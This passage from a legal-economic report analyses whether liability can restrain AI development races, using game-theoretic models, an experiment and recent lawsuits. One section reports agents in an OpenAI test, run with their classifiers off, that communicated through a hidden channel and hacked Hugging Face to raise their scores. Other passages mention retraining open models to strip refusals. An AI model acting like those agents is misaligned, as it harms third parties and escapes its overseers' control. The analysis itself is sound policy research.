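A firm that loses the race may also go out of business. Trout describes a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can go bankrupt through poor profits or accident claims. If claims are the main danger, the firm may take more care than is efficient. If poor profits are the main danger, it takes too little, and less than other firms that could not pay a large judgment. Studies have found that companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries, although a shortage of money could also explain this.

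Competition sometimes improves safety for customers, because firms that sell similar products may compete on safety. The evidence on how competition affects the safety of people who aren't customers comes mostly from studies of pollution. One study found that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted that finding. Trout thinks there are too few studies to support a confident conclusion.

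### A race between two firms

Two developers compete for a prize worth, say, $100 billion. Each can be careful or fast. If they choose the same speed, each expects to receive $50 billion. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast firm expects $80 billion and the careful one $20 billion. Each fast firm causes an expected $40 billion in harm to outsiders. The table shows what one firm expects to earn, in billions of dollars.

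| The firm's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 20 |
| Fast, no liability | 80 | 50 |
| Fast, expected liability of 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Fast, expected liability of 40 | 40 | 10 |

Without liability, a firm earns 30 more by going fast than by being careful, whatever its rival does, so both go fast. Each then expects to earn 50, the same as if both were careful, but outsiders now bear an expected harm of 80.

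Firms choose to be careful when expected liability exceeds 30, the amount each gains by going fast. If each firm must pay for all the harm it causes, its expected liability from going fast is 40, so both are careful and neither owes anything. If firms pay for only half the harm, expected liability is 20 and both race. Liability this weak lowers each firm's expected profit from 50 to 30 without slowing the race, and outsiders recover only half of what they lose.

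If the prize doubles to 200, a fast firm expects 160 against a careful rival, which expects 40, and firms at equal speeds expect 100 each. Going fast gains a firm 60, so even full liability of 40 does not deter it from racing. Each firm races and expects 60 after damages, although each would expect 100 if both were careful. In general, expected liability has to exceed 30% of the prize to deter racing, so full liability for a harm of 40 is enough only if the prize is below about 133.

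In the accident model, making the injurer pay for all the harm was enough because skipping a precaution saved real resources. In the race, the prize is 200 at any speed, so whatever one firm gains by going faster, its rival loses, and outsiders are harmed as well. Damages equal to the outsiders' harm make a firm count their loss but not its rival's. Such damages may therefore not be enough to stop it from rushing. The game leaves out customers who would benefit from getting a useful technology earlier, which might justify some hurry.

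Courts could close the gap with punitive damages. With a prize of 200, the total award would have to be a little more than one and a half times the harm. But Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier depends on how often injurers escape payment, not on what they hoped to win, so it would not justify the extra award here. With a prize of 1,400, the total would have to exceed 420, which is more than ten times the harm. The punitive part would then exceed the Supreme Court's nine-to-one guideline.

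### Setting liability at the right level for two competitors

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how the value of winning can weaken the incentive to be safe. Their model doesn't include courts or damages, and neither do most later ones.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes an exception. Each firm in its model has a new AI technology that may be unsafe, and can release it now or test it for a period first. A safe technology earns a monopolist a profit of 1 per period and gives customers a benefit of C. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm releases it, and the firm then withdraws it. The catastrophe costs society D, of which the firm pays L.

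For a single firm, the most profitable timing is also best for society when the firm's liability is L = D/(1 + C), where D is the harm to everyone else and C is the customers' gain divided by the firm's. This is less than the full harm because the firm ignores the benefit to its customers as well as the harm to others. If customers gain as much as the firm does, the right liability is half the harm.

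A numerical example shows the effect of competition. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10 and customers would gain 1 from the technology, which makes 5 the right liability for a single firm. The technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a test would reveal with certainty whether it is. If the firm releases now, it has an 80% chance of earning 1 and a 20% chance of paying 5, an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. A firm without rivals would therefore wait for the test.

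When there is a rival, the firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market in the second period, rather than half, if both technologies turn out to be safe. With a 72% chance that both are safe, the extra 30 percentage points are worth 0.3 × 0.72, or 0.216, which is more than the expected loss of 0.2. Both firms therefore release without testing, even though liability is at the level that made a single firm choose correctly. Each expects 0.34 over the two periods, compared with 0.44 if both had waited.

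The 72% figure depends on the two technologies sharing many flaws. If their risks were independent, the chance that both are safe would be 64% and the lead would be worth only 0.192. A firm would then wait if it expected its rival to wait, but would release if it expected its rival to release, because the two would split the market and therefore the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out". More generally, they find that races become more likely as AI systems grow more alike, since a latecomer with a safe product is then more likely to face a safe competitor that already has the customers.

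Higher liability would stop the race in this example. Once L exceeds about 6.2, which is well below the full harm of 10, each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. The extra liability has no downside here because the test is perfect, so a firm that waits never releases an unsafe product. Real tests miss some flaws, so even a firm that tested carefully would face some risk of paying L, and a higher L could deter it from releasing a product that was, on balance, worth having.

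Choi and colleagues suggest dealing with the race separately, by reducing the advantage of going first and the similarity between systems. They doubt that governments have many ways of doing either, and think direct regulation may be justified. In their model, when tests are poor and the technologies are similar, each firm may also hold back instead of racing and let the other find out whether the product is safe, even though both would earn more by releasing at once.

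Qi (2026) claims in the preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that a tax equal to the harm from a release does not correct the rush to be first unless the government also sets a minimum standard. In Qi's numerical example, the tax delays release from 0.38 to 0.78, but the best date for society is 2.64.

Those numbers deserve little weight. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, is marked "preliminary and incomplete", and is inconsistent. One lemma rules out an equilibrium in which both firms release at the same moment before a monopolist would, but the main proposition describes such an equilibrium. The tax is also lower than it appears, because Qi multiplies it by each firm's market share. When two firms split the market equally, each pays for only half of the harm attributed to it in the calculation of the social optimum. Part of the remaining rush could therefore come from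 a tax that is too low. The race with a prize of 200 and the model by Choi and colleagues are better grounds for believing that firms can keep racing even when they are charged the right amount for harm.

### Races without liability

One version of Gan's model comes close to including a liability rule. In the model, three developers decide how much of their computing power to use for research that makes their AI systems more capable. More of this research brings the prize closer and improves a developer's odds of winning it, but also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing developers have a 75% chance of catastrophe. He then changes what each developer takes into account.

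| What each developer takes into account | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the danger it adds, and its chance of beating rivals | 50% | 75% |
| All of the danger it adds, and its chance of beating rivals | 3.1% | 33% |
| A third of the danger it adds, with no reward for beating rivals | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule chosen for the three developers' joint benefit | 0.06% | 6% |

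The second row resembles a rule that makes each developer liable for the losses it imposes on the other two. It cuts the risk by more than half, but the risk is still over five times as high as under the common rule. Liability to the rest of society would deter the developers further if they could pay, but in this model a catastrophe destroys everything they own.

The exact figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Gan assumed, rather than measured, how strongly the contest rewards speed, choosing the level that makes racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. The results also depend on the order in which he makes the changes. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if he removes it first, and 39% if he removes it second. The average is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the original chance of catastrophe is 25%. Even so,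 both forces matter in these calculations, and a liability rule that covered only the danger would leave the contest in place.

When Gan required every developer to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the developers raced faster, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to about 54%. Negligence law would have a similar problem if courts asked whether a developer had done enough safety work but not whether it was moving too fast. Speed would then be like the level of activity in Shavell's model, which strict liability restrains better than negligence does.

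*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models how a firm's expectations about its rival affect whether it races. Two firms develop more capable systems while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower rate. If either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, they can keep to a safe pace (pacing), and racing is no longer an equilibrium because at least one firm would do better by changing its strategy. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so each firm races if it expects the other to race. Greater patience and faster progress on safety both favour pacing.

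Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms bore any of society's losses, but they do not model a liability rule. Damages would presumably have the same effect as a greater danger, because they would raise the cost of a disaster to the firm. A moderate increase in that cost might then make a slower pace possible but not certain. The firms would still need a reason to expect each other to slow down, such as a law that plainly applied to both.

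A firm may race even when it expects the race to be bad for it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. They show that when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Once the market passes a critical size, the firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

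The paper's abstract lists mergers, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public competitor as policies that could help, but not liability. A firm that leaves the race can avoid damages for accidents it would have caused, but it is still exposed to a shared catastrophe. Liability could therefore give it a reason to leave that fear of the catastrophe does not. This works only for harms that leave victims able to sue and a firm able to pay. Liability might also reduce safety in markets with few firms, where the model implies that extra resources can make development safer, because a firm that had just paid a large judgment might have less to spend on safety.

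UChicago Harris also reports Bueno de Mesquita's view that AI companies may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because such rules relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. In the two-firm race, stricter liability can benefit the firms in the same way. With a prize of 200, each firm expects a payoff of 60 if liability is 40. If liability rises to 61, both become careful, pay no damages and expect 100. Firms that cannot trust each other to slow down could therefore be better off under a stricter law, if it binds them both.

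### When only one firm is liable

Suppose the prize is 100 and only one of the two firms must pay for the harm it causes. Its rival owes nothing and goes fast. The liable firm then expects 10 if it also goes fast and 20 if it is careful, so it becomes careful, which raises the rival's expected share of the prize from 50 to 80.

The law still reduces expected harm to outsiders from 80 to 40, but the firm that takes less care is now likely to lead the industry. If only the winner's technology could do serious harm, expected harm would fall by a fifth rather than by half, because a careless firm would win 80% of the time instead of always. With a prize of 200, one-sided liability would not slow even the liable firm, which would expect 60 from racing and 40 from being careful.

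The firm that escapes liability might be a foreign developer beyond the courts' reach, which is why opponents say liability would help China. It might also be a domestic startup with few assets to lose, unless the law made its richer rivals share the damages.

The effect of restraining one firm depends heavily on how its unrestrained rival reacts. In the two-firm race, the rival does not react, because going fast gains it 30 whatever the other firm does. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. A law could make that commitment more convincing than a company's promise. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when its safety measures fell behind, as Qi recounts. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't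 actually help anyone" if other companies carried on.

Gan finds that how rivals react to one developer's restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, if one slows down slightly, the others slow down too when the prize is worth more than three times what each would have without winning it, and speed up when it is worth less. If one developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that level, so the industry gets only part of the safety that the rule would bring if it applied to everyone.

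### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that firms work out their best strategy and follow it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead observed how people behaved. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a new technology. The analysis covers 338 people.

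In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. Against a safe opponent it earned 2.4, compared with 1 for safe development, and against an unsafe opponent it earned 2, compared with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end received 100 units, or the two split them if they were level.

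A winner who had played unsafe could lose everything, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which they had done so. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. After a tie, each player faced a risk based on their own play.

This penalty resembles a ruinous court judgment, although the players harmed only themselves. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and people often played unsafe in every group. A player's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. It is mildly discouraging for the liability proposal that a more likely penalty produced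 no detectable increase in care, but this does not show that penalties have no effect. The 90% group's most common rate of unsafe play was lower, and every version of the game gave players a strong reason to hurry.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

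The finding about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out how the player had begun the game (p = 0.113). For players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest slightly more unsafe play by those ahead. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, and they caution against reading the results as cause and effect. Every group faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival.

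If the pattern holds for companies, liability that binds only one developer is less reliable. A developer that slowed down because of the law would see its rival pull ahead without taking the same care. In the experiment, players made more unsafe choices when they were behind and when their opponent played unsafely. Liability that applied to both developers from the start would have a better chance of working, because players who saw their opponent play safe were more likely to do so themselves.

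## Who answers for harm done by an AI system, and what must be proved

Damages can slow a developer in a competitive race only if victims are likely to win them. A victim cannot sue the AI system, which is not a person in law and owns nothing. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, started from that premise when it examined English law, according to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement*. The victim must instead find a responsible person or company and prove a case against them.

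### Proving negligence

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and loss. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to order stock, and the agent corrupts a supplier's database. The supplier could sue the shop, the developer of the underlying model, or a software company that adapted the model for shops.

It must first show that the defendant owed it a duty to take reasonable care. US courts readily find a duty to avoid injuring strangers or damaging their property, but seldom a duty to spare them purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from the area, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. By that reasoning, firms that lose sales while the supplier repairs its database would probably have no claim, so the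 developer would not pay for that part of the harm.

To prove a breach of that duty, the claimant has to name something the defendant should have done, such as denying the agent permission to change a supplier's records. When several companies were involved in the system, each can point to a precaution that another could have taken. Mondaq's *AI Liability* reports that the Taskforce expects the standard of care to depend heavily on the facts and sees possible liability for the developer of the model, the developer of the application and the business that uses it.

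A developer may also argue that it could not have foreseen what its model would do. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026), a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, compares the developer to the maker of a die, who cannot know the next roll but can calculate that a given number has about a 0.01% chance of coming up five times in a row. The legal test is likewise whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact event was not. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. OpenAI cannot predict which conversation will go badly, but it knows that many of its users are vulnerable. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill.

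To prove causation, the claimant must usually show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken care. Mondaq's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* reports that Mark Geistfeld, a law professor drafting principles on AI liability for the American Law Institute, compares the difficulty of proving this to lawsuits over medicines and toxic substances. In those cases, the evidence often shows only that something raised the odds of harm.

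If 20 in every million users of a chatbot would suffer a certain harm anyway, and a careless training decision raises the number to 30, the decision caused 10 of the 30 cases. Each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that it caused theirs, so all 30 lose. If the decision instead raises the number to 50, the chance is 60%. All 50 victims could then win, and the developer would pay for 20 cases it did not cause.

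The claimant must also have suffered a loss. If an agent escapes from a test and someone stops it before it does any damage, nobody can claim compensation, even if the developer was as careless as one whose agent emptied a bank's accounts.

The developer holds much of the evidence, including training records, test results and logs of what an agent did. US claimants can demand these documents, but often only after a judge has accepted that their complaint describes a valid claim. They then need expensive experts to interpret the documents.

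A claimant must prove all four elements to win. If the chances of proving them are independent, at 80% for duty, 60% for breach, 60% for causation and 90% for loss, the claimant has about a 26% chance of winning. At those odds, the developer that left out the $10 million safeguard in the earlier example would expect to pay $7.8 million a year in damages, which is less than the safeguard costs.

### Claims that do not depend on carelessness

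In product liability, a claimant can allege a manufacturing defect, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Manufacturing defects matter least for AI because copies of a model are identical. In many states, a claimant who alleges an unsafe design must prove that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative. An engineer can test an alternative design for a car by moving the fuel tank and repeating the crash test, but retraining a model to remove one failure may introduce others, and few claimants could afford the retraining.

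A separate safeguard, such as an age check or a limit on what an agent may delete, is easier to propose because an expert can test the same model with and without it. Hilbert notes that most courts have examined digital products feature by feature, although one treated a whole Character.AI chatbot as a product.

California makes design claims easier to prove. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Hilbert would create a similar presumption for AI. When a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. This would help claimants when only the company has the evidence, but they would still have to trace the harm to the system.

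Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the injured person does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, applies this rule to activities that are not in common usage and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

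The first condition excludes activities that threaten only data or money. It might cover an AI system that could disable a power grid, if even careful developers cannot make it safe. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties. If a developer answers a negligence claim by saying that no precaution would have stopped its agents, it helps to prove that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

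Common usage is the larger obstacle. A developer can argue that AI is in common usage because hundreds of millions of people use it. The claimant can reply that only a few companies train frontier models, but that may not be enough. The *Restatement* treats transmitting electricity as common usage, although few companies do it, because power lines are everywhere and people are used to them. The claimant could describe the activity more narrowly, as running hundreds of hacking agents with their safeguards off. That is uncommon, but it also suggests that reasonable care would have removed much of the danger, which undermines the first condition.

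A statute could remove both conditions. The law professor Bryan Choi points out in *Product liability*, a DT Next editorial, that lawmakers imposed strict liability on aviation in its early days.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity. According to the complaint described in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's servers to get data that would improve their scores. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The complaint also says that they stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and reached parts of the company's production systems (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face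 hack*, 2026). The campaign lasted four and a half days, according to Hilbert.

Hugging Face would have had a fairly strong negligence case against OpenAI. It knew who had attacked it, the agents left extensive records, and an intrusion is a foreseeable result of testing hacking agents without their usual safeguards. A product liability claim would have been harder, because OpenAI ran the test internally and had not sold anyone the product that did the damage.

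But Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, and Nvidia then agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). AI companies may have commercial reasons not to sue one another, and if the victim doesn't sue, the developer pays nothing, even if it was clearly at fault.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued instead, in San Francisco on 29 September. It relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which prohibits knowingly entering a computer system without permission. The act allows the owner or lessee of the system or its data to sue, and LASST is neither. It therefore brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks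 another law. It seeks an injunction against unauthorised access by OpenAI and its agents, but no damages.

A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says that, to its knowledge, no AI agent has hacked it. It claims it was injured because it had to divert staff and money from its normal activities to educate regulators and the public about the incident.

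The Supreme Court of California considered this kind of injury in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*. In a passage quoted by the law firm GMSR, the court held that resources an organisation spends to counter an unlawful practice can count as lost money or property. The organisation must have been pursuing a genuine, pre-existing mission that the practice threatened, and the spending must be separate from the cost of the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that LASST warns people about AI anyway, so the hack caused it no extra spending. LASST could answer that it had to drop other work. The 2023 ruling does not settle that dispute, since it decided only that the medical association had enough evidence to go to trial.

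LASST also has to address the word "knowingly". According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

The allegation about the agents would require the court to treat software as capable of knowing something on a company's behalf. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises five factors that Daniel Gervais and John Nay have proposed for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They are the system's initiative, its persistence towards a goal, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and the setting in which it operates. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed considerable initiative and persistence.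 However, the factors are not yet a legal test, and US agency law has traditionally treated a computer program as a tool of its user.

The allegation about employees is more conventional but needs evidence about particular people. Wilful blindness generally means someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Switching off the classifiers shows OpenAI accepted some risk, but does not prove that anyone there expected the agents to enter another company's systems. The complaint also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. That attack became public only after July, but the claim would be much stronger if OpenAI's staff knew about it when they ran the test.

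A new California statute helps LASST. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which lawyers usually call AB 316 after the bill that created it, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so AB 316 does not create strict liability, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains. The argument it rules out had little success before. Air Canada, for example, lost a case in which it argued that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity.

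AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but OpenAI could still argue that no employee knew what the agents were doing, because LASST has to prove knowledge. The statute applies to AI that has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", so LASST may need to show that it was injured itself before it can rely on the statute.

OpenAI acknowledges that the incident was serious but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The case appears to be at an early stage, and news outlets had not reported a ruling by the start of December 2026.

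### A person who uses a model to break into companies

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The criminal is clearly liable, and the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue an intruder for certain losses. If the victim cannot identify the intruder, or the intruder has no money, the developer is the obvious alternative defendant.

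The same statute does not allow civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so a victim cannot use it to sue a developer for building a model with weak safeguards. The victim can still bring a negligence claim under state law, because the exclusion applies only to claims under the statute.

The developer will argue that the criminal's choice, not its own, caused the harm. Courts often accept that a deliberate crime by someone else ends a defendant's responsibility, but not when the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front door may be liable for a burglary. A developer that tests its models for hacking ability and trains them to refuse criminal requests can hardly call hacking unforeseeable. Its better defence is that it took reasonable care. That defence would be weak if the same account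 had spent weeks asking for ransom notes and ways to steal passwords. It might well succeed if the criminal had divided the attack into innocent-looking requests across many accounts.

Developers that test and publish more also create more evidence of what they foresaw. The usual standard limits the advantage of testing less, because it covers dangers that a company should have known about as well as those it knew about.

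Victims could instead accuse the developer of aiding the crime, but that is harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to keep the group's supporters off their services. The case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but a developer that sells the same service to everyone could make a similar argument.

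If the victim wins, the court has to divide responsibility. Suppose a company loses $10 million, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the criminal, 20% to the developer and 10% to the company for ignoring security warnings. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer pays $2 million and the victim never recovers the criminal's $7 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect both defendants' shares from either of them, so the developer may have to pay $9 million. States differ on which rule applies, so the developer's incentive to prevent misuse could be more than four times as strong in one state as in another.

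The same questions arise when the crime is violent. A woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI. She alleges that the suspect planned the attack with help from ChatGPT, according to DT Next.

### An open-weight model that others have altered

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to help with hacking and then publishes its weights. Someone else retrains it to comply and posts the new version online, and a criminal uses that version to attack a hospital.

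New York's highest court has ruled on machines with altered safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The court held that the maker was not liable for the design, because a substantial alteration after the sale had caused the injury. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the court held that a maker could still be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable alteration. Other states give foreseeability more weight in design claims, which would help the hospital because AI developers know that people can retrain published models to remove refusals.

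A warning protects the hospital much less than it protects a factory worker. The criminal chose the altered model because it was dangerous, and the hospital would never see a warning addressed to users.

Causation is also hard to prove. The criminal can run the model on a private computer, so the developer has no log of the attack, and the hospital may never learn which model was involved. Even if police seize the computer, the developer can argue that the criminal would otherwise have used another open model. If courts accept that argument, each successive developer that releases a dangerous capability will face less legal risk than the one before it.

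Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center suggest classifying AI systems the way medieval English law classified animals, by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. A city's chatbot is like a small dog with an owner, while a low-risk open model that thousands of developers have copied is like a fox, which people tolerated. Medieval communities considered wolves dangerous and beyond control, and killed them. By those two tests, the model that attacked the hospital would be a wolf. Nobody can eliminate a model once thousands of people have copied it, so most of the practical choices come before release.

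### Dividing blame among the people who shaped a system

Hilbert's solution to these cases is to list the human choices behind an AI system. For each choice, he asks who made it, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and how much of the blame it should carry. He sorts the choices into five layers, which apply to the three cases roughly as follows.

| Layer of choice | Hugging Face | Criminal using a hosted model | Altered open-weight model |
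|---|---|---|---|
| 0. What the system should optimise | OpenAI | Developer | Original developer |
| 1. Training data, design and feedback | OpenAI | Developer | Original developer, then whoever retrained it |
| 2. Setting and safeguards | OpenAI | Developer or deployer | Whoever distributes or hosts the altered version |
| 3. Instructions | OpenAI | Criminal | Criminal |
| 4. Watching for harm and responding | OpenAI | Developer or deployer | In practice, hardly anyone |

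The framework works best for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI trained the models, switched off the classifiers, set the task and had the job of watching the agents, so nobody else shares the blame. Hilbert argues that when agents behave unexpectedly in pursuit of a goal that people chose, those people are more responsible for choosing it. This is a good moral answer to the claim that the agents acted alone, but it does not help LASST prove its own injury or show what OpenAI's employees knew.

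For the hosted model, the framework separates the developer's choices from the criminal's but does not set how much each should pay. Hilbert would assign more responsibility to those whose intentions were closer to the harmful result, which puts the largest share on the criminal, who is the least likely to pay. Where contributions cannot be separated, he would use joint and several liability. He also points to US law on toxic waste, which requires a polluter to show why it should not pay for the whole clean-up.

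The altered open model is the hardest case. Hilbert says that removing safeguards should make the developer less liable and the people who deploy and use the altered model more liable. He also thinks that adequate warnings could shift responsibility to them without stifling open-source work, and notes that open models can be useful when closed ones refuse to help on safety grounds. For the hospital, however, this would shift blame from a company it can find to people it probably can't find. It could also reward a developer for giving up the ability to monitor its model. A court could avoid this by treating the decision to publish the weights as the careless act, if the developer knew how easily others could remove the safeguards.

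Hilbert overstates how much of the framework courts have already adopted. He says that a court held a company liable for an AI system that screened job applicants, but the 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* only allowed an applicant's claim to proceed. He also lists investors alongside developers at layer 0, although shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts under company law.

### Contracts that move the cost to customers

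A contract can change who finally pays, whatever a court decides about blame. The Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating AI liability among businesses in England. The two common terms that matter most are liability caps, which limit what one party can recover from the other, and indemnities, which are promises to cover the other party's losses.

Suppose the shop in the first example pays the developer $200,000 a year, and its agent does $5 million of damage to the supplier. The contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If the supplier sues the shop and wins, the shop pays $5 million and can recover at most $200,000, or 4%, from the developer. The supplier never signed the contract, so it could sue the developer directly, but if the shop had agreed to indemnify the developer, the developer could then recover the damages from the shop.

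AB 316 covers businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it, so the shop cannot argue in its defence that the agent acted on its own, even if the shop knew little about how the model worked. The shop can still argue that the developer was at fault.

Moving the cost to the shop makes sense if the shop was the least-cost avoider, perhaps because it could have limited the agent's access to suppliers' records. If the damage came from a flaw in training, the shop could not have found or fixed it, and the indemnity removes much of the developer's reason to do so. The indemnity also protects the developer only as far as the shop can pay, so if the shop goes bankrupt, a developer that has lost in court must pay the supplier itself.

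Competition can improve these terms because large customers can take their business elsewhere. Several developers already promise to protect business customers from copyright claims over their models' output. Small businesses have less bargaining power, and people who aren't customers have no part in the negotiation.

### Suits by state attorneys general

State attorneys general can sue when a victim won't, or when each victim has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. California's attorney general can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without showing that anyone lost money or property, so could bring much the same case as LASST without the dispute over whether LASST was injured.

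The state could also ask for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Hilbert reports that investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents in the Hugging Face campaign. Even if a court counted each action as a separate violation, which is doubtful, the maximum would be $44 million, less than the $100 million that a one-month lead was worth in the earlier example.

States can win much more when many of them act together. According to Hilbert, attorneys general from more than 41 states have taken action over social media's effects on young people. DT Next reports that Meta recently agreed to pay states billions of dollars and start changing its policies towards children.

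Injunctions can affect a race more directly than money can. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, Lotz reports. Florida courts grant a temporary injunction only if the applicant shows that it is likely to win the case, that it faces irreparable harm that damages could not remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest. A judge might hesitate to halt all of a company's development when only some of its products or tests were unlawful. An order against testing hacking agents without adequate isolation would be easier to justify and supervise, but it would slow the company less.

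The Florida request would also restrain only one competitor. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 12 November, nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze advanced AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. An order against all five would keep any one of them from overtaking the others, but developers outside the case could continue. The nonprofits may also have to show an injury of their own before a judge considers the request.

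## Harms too large for a firm to pay for

A plaintiff who wins in court recovers little if the defendant cannot pay. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof when it could owe more in damages than it owns. Such a firm has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that it could never pay.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans a project that has a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the harm occurs, the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected liability is 0.1% of that, or $50 million. This is 5% of the expected harm, even if victims are certain to win in court.

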